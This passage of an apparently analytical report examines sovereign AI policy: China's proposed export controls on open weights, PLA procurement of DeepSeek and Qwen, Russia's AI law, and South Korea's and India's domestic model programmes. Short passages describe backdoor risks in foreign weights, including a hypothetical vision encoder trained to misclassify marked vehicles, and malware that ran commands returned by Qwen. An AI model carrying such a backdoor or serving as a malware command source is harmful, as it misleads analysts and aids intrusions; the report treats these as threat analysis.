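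The ministry promises what it calls near-immediate approval for open releases. According to Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry says it wants to support open-source development and that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. But even an automatic licence would add a step between the developer and the public, and officials could later slow or withdraw approval. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so.

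The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for work such as building their AI skills. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it. A government outside the organisation might get licences later or not at all, so its access could come to depend on relations with Beijing.

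The exemption for published technology is more secure, because no licence can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It applies only to what a developer has published, which rarely includes training code or intermediate checkpoints. If a ministry wanted a Chinese company to help continue a model's pretraining, the company might need an export licence, even though the ministry had downloaded the model freely.

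### The interim registration duty

The catalogue changes are only a proposal, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The duty covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad, takeovers by foreign owners and any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must also register exports begun but not finished by 16 October.

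The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) says that companies must register the licensing of model weights to foreign users. It warns them not to confuse registration, which is not a form of permission, with the proposed licences, which are not yet in force. It is less clear whether open releases, which involve no signed contract, must be registered. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. It also finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system.

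According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. In these first reported cases, the whole process took at most six days. This suggests the delay is short, although two well-known companies whose approval state media chose to publicise may not be typical. Releases that developers could previously make on their own now involve a government form.

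The comment period ended on 15 November. Soon afterwards, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* defended the changes as routine but still called them proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also describes them as proposed. The ministries had announced no final rules by then and may still change the tests or the terms for open releases. Meanwhile, developers have a reason to publish large models early, because the rules will not cover anything already public when they take effect.

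### What a stored copy cannot replace

If Meta terminates a licence, a downloaded model still works. The June order did not affect any open-weight model, and Announcement 48 exempts published ones. These cases support Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to store open weights. A state should also store the software needed to run them.

Storing a model's weights costs very little. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each and fit on a single ordinary disk. To run the model for even a small number of users, a ministry would need at least two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, because one such server has only about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. A state has to buy this hardware before a crisis, because it cannot use the stored weights without it.

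Access to future models is harder to secure than a copy of a current one. A state can update a stored model's knowledge by continuing to pretrain it on recent text, as Singapore did with Llama, but this will not give it the reasoning or programming skills of a model trained with much more computation or better methods. An ageing model may be good enough to translate manuals for years, but it may soon be inadequate for cyber defence, where opponents will be using newer models.

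Pretraining a model at home protects against a cut-off only if the result is better than the foreign models already archived. Outside the United States and China, a new national model would probably be weaker at first than the best archived foreign one, and would overtake it only if foreign releases stopped for long enough. Until then, a ministry that fears a cut-off but trusts the weights would do better to use the archive.

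A complete stop would also require several governments to act. China's draft would leave American open weights available, and developers elsewhere publish models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that extended export controls to some model weights, though not to published ones. The Trump administration never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026, according to Habertürk's *ABD'den gelişmiş yapay zeka çiplerine erişimi kısıtlama hamlesi*. A government that trusts only one of the two big producers has much less protection. If it has ruled out Chinese weights for fear of backdoors, an American decision to stop publishing would leave it with few strong alternatives.

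Preserving skills is a better argument for some domestic pretraining. A country that has only ever fine-tuned foreign models would need years to assemble the data, engineers and experience to train one from scratch, and it might no longer be able to buy the training methods on China's list. Regular pretraining of small or medium-sized models would preserve those skills at much lower cost than trying to match the frontier, much as some countries keep a shipyard in work between orders for warships. Small runs may not teach enough to make a much larger one succeed, because some engineering problems appear only at scale.

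Governments outside the two leading countries have split almost evenly between training language models from scratch and building on existing open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Of the 40 whose development method is disclosed, 17 start from scratch, 19 start from existing open weights and 4 do both. The count includes projects of very different sizes and does not show why each government chose its method, so it cannot measure how much fears about supply influenced those choices. But it shows that many officials regard a model built on foreign weights as sovereign enough.

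Some of those models depend on Chinese releases more than their names suggest. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Announcement 48 cannot affect that model, because DeepSeek V3's weights are already public. If the Japanese developers wanted to build version 4 on a future DeepSeek model of more than two trillion weights, the draft would make its release depend on a Chinese licence. They could switch to another base model, but would have to repeat much of the adaptation and testing.

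Domestic pretraining also leaves a state dependent on foreign chips. Another Lawfare article compares China's open models with its earlier telecoms exports and argues that weights are useless without the technology around them. It gives the example of Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to win back some control over a network it could no longer do without. A model on isolated servers is easier to replace than a national telephone network, but both need equipment that few countries can make.

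The rule that repealed the Biden-era controls also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have an American parent and meet certain reporting conditions. A government agency in one of these countries could keep running a stored model on a few servers it already owns, but pretraining a model takes far more chips. Apertus took 6 million processor-hours, equivalent to about 4,000 chips running for two months. Under the new rule, an agency would need a US licence before it could buy that many.

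## Chinese and Russian use of foreign weights and rules for domestic models

The United States could refuse DeepSeek without giving up much because American companies already had good models. China and Russia had less choice in 2023 and 2024, when Meta published many of the best downloadable weights and neither government trusted American suppliers. The actions of their researchers, armed forces and lawmakers help to show whether states refuse foreign weights on principle or only once they have comparable domestic models.

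### ChatBIT

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Pomfret and Pang (2024) made the paper widely known in a Reuters article that November. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to process intelligence and answer questions for operational planning. They hoped to extend it to training simulations and command decisions.

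Almost all of ChatBIT's training data came from Meta's pretraining of Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the ChatBIT team used 100,000 records of military dialogue. Even if each record ran to 1,000 tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, compared with the two trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 2.

Claims about ChatBIT's quality grew as the story spread. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. Reuters had reported more vaguely that ChatBIT beat some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they measured capability.

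The paper is even weaker evidence of official adoption, since it does not claim that any unit had put ChatBIT into service. Six people can do this work with a downloaded model and a few graphics cards, without a procurement decision or senior approval. Meta said any PLA use of its models was unauthorised because its licence then barred military work.

ChatBIT shows that some military researchers were willing to build on American weights when they had other options. By September 2023, the Chinese companies Baichuan and Alibaba had both released models of about the same size. However, the ChatBIT team may have started work before then, and an experiment on an isolated machine carries little risk.

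### What Chinese military buyers ask for

RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, still used ChatBIT as its central case a year later. By then Chinese military buyers were asking for Chinese models. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, and in June the American security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly. Its more specific judgement that the PLA was using them for intelligence work relied on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system.

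Procurement notices are better evidence. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools (*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, 2025). They concede that the number is small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

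Two later reviews cover a longer period. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of AI-related notices from the three years to April 2026. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the House select committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records in that investigation. The table lists notices from both reviews.

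| Date | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A range for practising cyber attacks | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
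| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

A notice records what a unit wanted to buy, but not what it received or whether the system worked. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Some notices may also appear twice under different dates. The House report describes a cyber-range notice of 10 July that lists "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases as the March 2025 notice in the table. Both reviews also come from people who advocate a policy, tighter chip controls in one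 case and wider bans on Chinese models in the other. But the notices themselves are PLA documents, and they are consistent with what PLA researchers write.

Those researchers do not trust DeepSeek unconditionally. Cheung and Lau cite analysts who worry that an open model could expose code, leak data or let an adversary manipulate it. One remedy they report combines shared verification, watermarks and multifactor authentication, which would help against leaks and intruders but would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Other authors complain that DeepSeek's answers are unstable and its choices of target too aggressive. Some of the technical analysis is poor. Researchers at an artillery academy recommend V3 for small platforms because R1 is too large, but both have 671 billion weights, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

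### American weights under a Chinese name

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not let companies sell to China, to run a model it called DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek had published only one model of that size, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted to run one that an American company had pretrained.

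Whoever wrote the notice may not have known where the model came from, or may not have cared. A model's name in a tender does not prove that the model is domestic. A rule against foreign weights would have to cover the base model, and the buyer would have to check it.

Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own without having the American models' weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, draws on more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by Jamestown, and finds that distillation is common in work linked to the PLA. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

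Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing, considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. It is unclear how much sensitive code they sent to OpenAI. They objected to a foreign company having access to their data, but accepted a foreign model's influence on how their own model behaved.

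That choice is defensible if leaks are the main fear, because hidden traits generally do not pass between unrelated base models and a programmer could check the summaries for errors.

### Whether distrust or quality explains the move

Cheung and Lau report that Chinese sources celebrate DeepSeek as a political achievement, a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty" that reduces dependence on Western technology. PLA authors also credit DeepSeek with needing less computing power and running on Huawei's chips, which matters because the PLA cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private contractor that won one of the largest DeepSeek contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors.

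The timing of the notices suggests that the military chose Chinese models for their quality and not only their origin. Chinese companies had published usable models since 2023, so a military that cared only about origin could have asked for them then. Apart from the GLM notice of October 2024, the notices in these reviews that name a Chinese model date from after the release of R1. Distrust of foreign models also cannot explain why buyers in 2025 named DeepSeek so much more often than Qwen, which is also Chinese. Fame may explain some of the difference, because R1 was front-page news. By 2026 buyers were naming several Chinese model families side by side, as one would expect once several were good enough.

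The PLA also seeks foreign chips, even though many of its notices require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, despite the argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In July 2024, one unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and insisted on Nvidia chips. Chinese chips still lagged behind. A chip is perhaps easier to trust than a set of weights because it has no built-in views, but it too can contain a backdoor or a remote off switch, and Chinese regulators have publicly raised that fear about Nvidia.

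Purchases since January 2025 are weak evidence of distrust, however. Since then, Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, which handle Chinese well and often have permissive licences, so a buyer who did not care about origin would probably choose them too. The period from mid-2023 to the end of 2024 is more informative because Llama was often the better model then. In those months researchers experimented with Llama, while the one known purchase request named GLM. None of the notices described in these reviews lists a model under an American name. Distrust could explain this, but so could Meta's licence terms, a contractor's caution, or the small number of units buying language models before R1.

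Model quality therefore seems to explain when the PLA began buying. Distrust may explain why American names are missing from the notices, and it probably explains why buyers want even Chinese models to run on isolated networks. The notices also leave out secret purchases, so the PLA's most sensitive systems could follow stricter rules or use models that no public tender mentions.

### China's registration rule for base models

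China's civilian regulators ruled out unregistered foreign weights while Chinese models were still behind foreign ones. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 the national committee for information security standards published technical requirements for the assessments, which required providers building on a third party's base model to use one already registered with the authorities. On a plain reading, nobody could offer the public a chatbot built on Llama, even a heavily fine-tuned one, unless Llama itself was registered. Meta had little reason to apply, since China blocks its apps.

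The tests show that regulators feared what a model might openly tell the public. A provider had to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first of which was violating "core socialist values." At least 90 percent of sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that the provider had marked for refusal. The clause protects the party from slanted answers but does little against backdoors, whose triggers these tests would not detect.

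It is also easy to change. The 2024 document was technical guidance rather than law, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The rule does not apply to military systems because the interim measures cover services offered to the public in China and expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A research team could therefore build ChatBIT on Llama without breaking the measures, and they do not currently cover a staff tool on a PLA network. Secrecy rules and the terms of each tender govern those systems instead.

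The rule may still affect the PLA indirectly. It gave companies that serve the Chinese public a reason to build on Chinese base models, and the PLA buys much of its AI from such companies. Foreign firms faced the same pressure. Apple offers OpenAI's ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen his company's AI for phones sold in China.

### Russia's two legal categories

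Russia's first AI law is Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). It covers large models and defines two privileged kinds. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that a large model must have at least a billion weights. The digital ministry explained the two privileged kinds when the government sent the bill to parliament, in a summary published by the technology site CNews (2026).

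| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company that creates the whole model | A Russian company that controls its key characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open licence |
| Data | Stored only in Russia | Stored only in Russia |
| Official check | Russian law and "traditional values" | Russian law and "traditional values" |

Goncharuk (2026) confirms in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that the signed law kept the distinction on foreign components. A Russian model fine-tuned from Qwen could probably qualify as national, because Alibaba publishes many Qwen models under the Apache licence. This depends largely on whether officials accept a complete set of pretrained weights as a "component", even though the weights supply most of the finished model's knowledge.

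The February draft was stricter. According to the business daily Kommersant (2026), developers would have needed certificates from the FSB, the domestic security service, and from the agency for technical and export control. They would also have had to train sovereign models only on datasets compiled in Russia. A source at a large Russian technology company told the paper that practically no fully sovereign products existed. The co-founder of Just AI, a Russian developer, said that only Sber, the state-controlled bank, was building a model entirely on its own. MWS AI, part of a telecoms group, estimated that matching foreign models from scratch would cost hundreds of billions of roubles, with no guarantee of comparable quality. These companies had an interest in looser rules, but their account is consistent with the June headline of Antipov (2026), on the security site SecurityLab, that Sber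 fits the sovereign category and Yandex, Russia's main search company, fits the national one.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) goes further and claims that almost all major Russian AI systems rest on foreign models. The documented cases are fewer. T-Bank, a large online bank, states in its published descriptions that it built its T-Lite and T-Pro models on Qwen 2.5 through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training its YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen weights, although it pretrained the smaller Lite version itself. Sber says that it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, but the largest one it has published shares the basic design of DeepSeek's V3. Anyone may copy a published design, and doing so brings no foreign weights with it. A strict reading of "only domestic components" could still cause Sber trouble.

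The law does not yet require anyone to give up foreign weights. RTVI (2026), a Russian-language broadcaster, reports that the government will decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. In September Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Vesti (2026), a state news service, that officials could now work out the criteria and the sectors, mentioning public administration and education. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in the law firm summary *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, had expected the first implementing rules that autumn.

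There is little public evidence of which models the Russian armed forces use, and no public set of tenders comparable to the PLA's. A March draft did not cover defence and security uses that other laws regulate, according to the trade site Sostav (2026). In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, LAMEHUG, that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese model hosted by the American company Hugging Face, and ran the commands it got back. The team attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. A poor answer from the model would mean one failed intrusion, a much smaller risk than putting the same model on a general staff's network.

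### Whether refusal waits for a domestic alternative

In China and Russia, rules and purchases fairly closely follow what domestic developers can supply, but officials may insist on a domestic model even if it is not the best available. When China's standards committee published its clause on base models in 2024, regulators had already approved several Chinese chatbots that were good enough for consumer services, even if Llama was sometimes better. Russian lawmakers reserved the strict category for models that perhaps only one company can make, left the second open to developers who use foreign weights, and put off deciding where either is compulsory.

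In the United States, the House committees want to extend federal restrictions to Chinese developers other than DeepSeek, but their report finds that the country lacks an open-weight model that competes at the price and performance the market demands. The report's first group of recommendations is to build one. Federal agencies can use closed American models in the meantime, so refusing Chinese models mainly hurts contractors who want cheap weights they can modify.

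The public record contains no clear counterexample from China or Russia, meaning a case in which either government barred foreign weights from a task for which it had no adequate model of its own.

Rejecting foreign models may also help a country develop its own. China's registration rule kept unregistered foreign models out of a very large consumer market just as Alibaba, Baichuan and others were looking for customers, and those customers helped pay for later models. State funding, a large supply of engineers and American chip controls also affected Chinese developers in the same years, so nobody can say how much the rule contributed. Russia is a weaker test because its market is much smaller and its developers have more trouble buying chips.

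## South Korea and India: public programmes for models trained at home

South Korea and India entered 2025 without a language model that could compete with the leading American and Chinese ones. Both governments have since paid domestic companies to pretrain models, although stronger foreign weights were free to download. South Korea required the companies it supported to train from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped one of the country's best-known technology companies for breaking that rule. Indian officials have discussed telling defence bodies to avoid foreign frontier models altogether.

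### The Korean competition

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to build an "independent" foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt). The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen consortia applied by the July deadline, Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reports. In August the ministry picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom (a mobile operator), Upstage (a startup), NC AI (which grew out of a games company), and Naver Cloud (whose parent runs the country's main search engine). The ministry planned to evaluate them in rounds and keep two.

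Most of the support came as data and computing power. The ministry set aside about 10 billion won (some $7 million) for datasets shared by all the teams, including material from the National Archives and the statistics office, and another 20 billion won for broadcast video, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The games site Inven Global adds that each team received 2.8 billion won to collect and process its own data. The government also lent LG, Upstage and NC AI graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud did not need the loan because they had won a separate tender to supply the chips.

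The ministry increased its computing support as the number of teams fell. In the second half of 2026 it offered about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half. Officials told iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, that six months' rent came to about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (roughly $80 million) for the three teams then remaining. At any normal rental price, that means each team had about 1,000 chips.

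All five teams promised to develop their models from scratch. Nobody had defined in much detail what "from scratch" meant for a model assembled from several networks, and this caused problems at the first evaluation.

### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025. Within days, the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu AI, because a small group of weights, which rescale the signals between layers, looked almost identical in the two models. Upstage showed its training logs in public, and other engineers pointed out that these weights tend to look alike even in unrelated models. The accuser withdrew the claim and apologised, according to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*.

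The claim against Naver Cloud was correct. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, answers questions about images as well as text. To do this it uses a vision encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes much as it does words. Naver had taken the encoder, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and had disclosed this in a technical report. In January it told critics that it had the technology to build its own but had chosen a proven component for efficiency and compatibility, and that this was standard in the industry.

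On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced that it had eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI from the government's AI foundation model competition (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Naver, NC consortiums eliminated from gov't AI foundation model competition*, 2026). The evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' ratings. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone.

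The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, gave the official grounds in a briefing that day, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduces in translation. He said the core requirement was that a team initialise a model's weights and then form them through its own training. Naver had kept the video and audio encoders frozen, so its training never changed their weights. Ryu encouraged teams to use open-source work but said they must not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes him as requiring teams to clear the weights completely and retrain with data they had acquired themselves. Naver was entitled to use the encoder, so the licence was not the problem.

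Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the system. The ministry did not count this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun. Ryu also said that Naver had not asked beforehand whether the borrowed encoder was acceptable.

His answers did not settle whether a team could use a borrowed encoder after training it further. He objected to the encoder because Naver had not updated it, which suggests that it might have passed with enough further training. But if a team must clear the weights completely, no amount of further training would be enough. The ministry promised more detailed criteria for the next round, which might replace the yes-or-no rule with points based on how much of the training a team does itself.

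The ministry then invited applications for the vacant place, but Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The startup Motif Technologies joined in February. Naver finished a new vision encoder in early March, less than two months after its elimination. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the encoder reportedly performs as well as Qwen's and recognises the *hareubang*, a carved stone figure from Jeju island, which foreign encoders identify only as a statue. Naver's quick development of a replacement supports its argument that the encoder was easy to swap, though in April the company had not decided whether to swap it in the model it had already published.

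### What counts as a domestic model

A model has several parts that can come from abroad. The table shows how Korean officials treated each of them at the January briefing.

| Part | How it can be foreign | Treatment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The team borrows from a published design | Allowed, if the team designs its own model |
| Code | The team reuses published programs | Allowed and encouraged |
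| Weights | The team keeps numbers that another developer trained | Not allowed if the team leaves them unchanged |
| Data | The team trains on text from foreign websites | The team must acquire the data itself, but officials set no rule on its origin |
| Distilled outputs | A foreign model writes the training examples | Officials did not mention this |

A defence ministry would worry less about borrowed designs and code than about borrowed weights. Evaluators criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for failing to credit open-source work properly. The science ministry treated that as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical defect, and both teams advanced.

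The test does not cover distillation. A team could start from random weights, train on millions of answers written by Qwen, and meet every requirement Ryu described. The new model could still pick up Qwen's visible slant, and the ministry would have little evidence of the distillation beyond the team's own records.

Naver's encoder carried a narrower risk than a complete foreign base model. An encoder that handles only pictures can't insert a government's view of Taiwan into a written summary, but it could hide a backdoor. If Alibaba had trained it to encode any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian lorry, an analyst using the model to sort reconnaissance photographs might never learn that a marked vehicle was a tank. Naver's later training could change how the language model interpreted the encoder's output, but not the output itself. There is no evidence that Alibaba did this.

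Ryu did not mention any such risk. He said teams should learn to train models by doing it, a reason that would equally rule out an American or French encoder. The rule was therefore mainly a way to build skills at home, and it is weak evidence about whether Korean officials distrust Chinese weights in particular.

A separate government project accepts a mixture of domestic and foreign models and measures independence by how much of the work domestic models do. Three consortia are building "AI for Everyone", a public AI service due to open on 15 December 2026. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report from South Korea's The Elec, at least half of each consortium's model use must come from Korean foundation models designed and trained in the country, and at least a further 30 percent must come from other Korean companies' models. Foreign models can therefore supply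 at most about a fifth of the use, and that share receives no public money.

### Later rounds and a much larger project

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had reached the third round. Motif was eliminated even though its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. That score was tenth in the world and the highest from any country outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Ryu explained that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. Critics had suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and found no sign of systematic memorisation.

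LG, by contrast, had the lowest benchmark score of the four, but experts and the public panel rated it first, according to the news agency Newspim (2026). The ministry was rewarding models that people could put to practical use, which is a reasonable aim for a public programme but differs from reaching 95 percent of frontier performance.

By September the government was reviewing its plan. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards. After reports that the ministry might cancel the final round, he promised to complete it and argued that industry also needs smaller models suited to particular fields. The ministry said it had not decided to end the project or set up a company for frontier models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the explanation that the field had changed. He argued that American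 and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and that the country had lacked a strategy.

Bae told a parliamentary committee on 23 October that work on a separate frontier project had begun in April because of Anthropic's Mythos model. He first considered giving the project to the competition's two winners, but raising their support from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. He instead planned a new call in which the state invests in the developer. Newspim (2026) reports that the committee discussed a 2027 budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3 billion), roughly 40 times the cost of half a year's chips for the three remaining teams. Bae said that models in the competition have 300 billion to one trillion weights, and that a frontier model would have between two trillion and about ten trillion.

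He also conceded that money alone would not produce a model of Mythos's class. At the same hearing, a lawmaker asked whether the government meant to spend over four trillion won to match a model it could not even use. Bae admitted that South Korea had no access to Mythos and called frontier AI a national strategic asset, according to Newspim. By November, the ministry was planning to choose the two finalists in February 2027 and to invite them first to join the frontier project.

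The measured gap between the Korean models and the frontier depends heavily on who tests them. LG built K-EXAONE 2.5 by training its second-round model further, and compared it with Chinese open-weight models. On an office automation test it scored 74.6, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM-5.3, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). But it scored about five points below GLM-5.3 on a software engineering test, and the DeepSeek model in the comparison is a light version, not the company's best.

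Independent scores were much less flattering. ITHome gives the Artificial Analysis figures for 2 December 2026, when the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 14 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | 11 |
| A.X-K2 | SK Telecom | 9 |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 8 |

In August, A.X-K2 had scored above 31, so most of its fall must come from the index, which became much harder between versions 4.1.1 and 5.0.2. ITHome also lists K-EXAONE without a version number, so its score may not reflect LG's latest work. Even so, Artificial Analysis measured all these models on the same version of the index, and the Korean ones were far behind both the leader and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which scored 38. A Korean ministry that trusted Amazon would have given up a good deal of capability by insisting on a domestic model.

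### The cybersecurity model and the armed forces

On 16 July 2026, a month after the American order that shut off Mythos 5, Bae announced that South Korea would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. He planned to train the existing sovereign models further on security data. He said attackers could now use AI to find and exploit weaknesses easily, so the country had to prepare its defences (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). One practical benefit of the competition was that the government already had Korean base models to adapt when a foreign supplier became unreliable.

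Two groups, SK Telecom with Upstage and Naver Cloud with LG, bid for the work by the 26 August deadline, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). Naver Cloud's consortium won, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Eight months earlier, the ministry had found Naver's model insufficiently independent, yet it entrusted a national security tool to a group led by the same company. The two decisions are compatible if the January ruling concerned one component and the rules of one contest, but they would be harder to reconcile if officials had considered Naver a security risk.

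Companies are also selling domestic models to the armed forces. Naver Cloud held a seminar on sovereign AI for defence in Daejeon in June 2026. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) describes Naver Cloud and NC AI as competing in a market where security and control of data matter most. ZDNet Korea reported in September that companies the ministry had eliminated were taking their technology into defence, shipbuilding and robotics. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 lists AI-based defence among its twelve strategic fields, separately from securing AI models. However, these sales efforts and projects are the companies' own, and no publicly known order obliges the Korean armed forces to use a model pretrained at home.

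### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time). It pays for much more than language models, including shared computing, datasets, training courses and finance for startups. The government has selected 12 companies and consortia to develop a total of 20 models. According to Newspim, 12 of these are general language models and 8 are smaller models for particular fields, and the shared computing pool has more than 38,000 GPUs.

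The best-known developer is Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. In 2025 it released Sarvam-M, built by further training a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it announced models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, trained from scratch with a focus on Indian languages. It published the weights under the Apache licence. BharatGen, another selected developer, makes models that cover India's 22 official languages. Soket and ZenteiQ have released smaller models, and several other companies expect to follow within 12 to 15 months.

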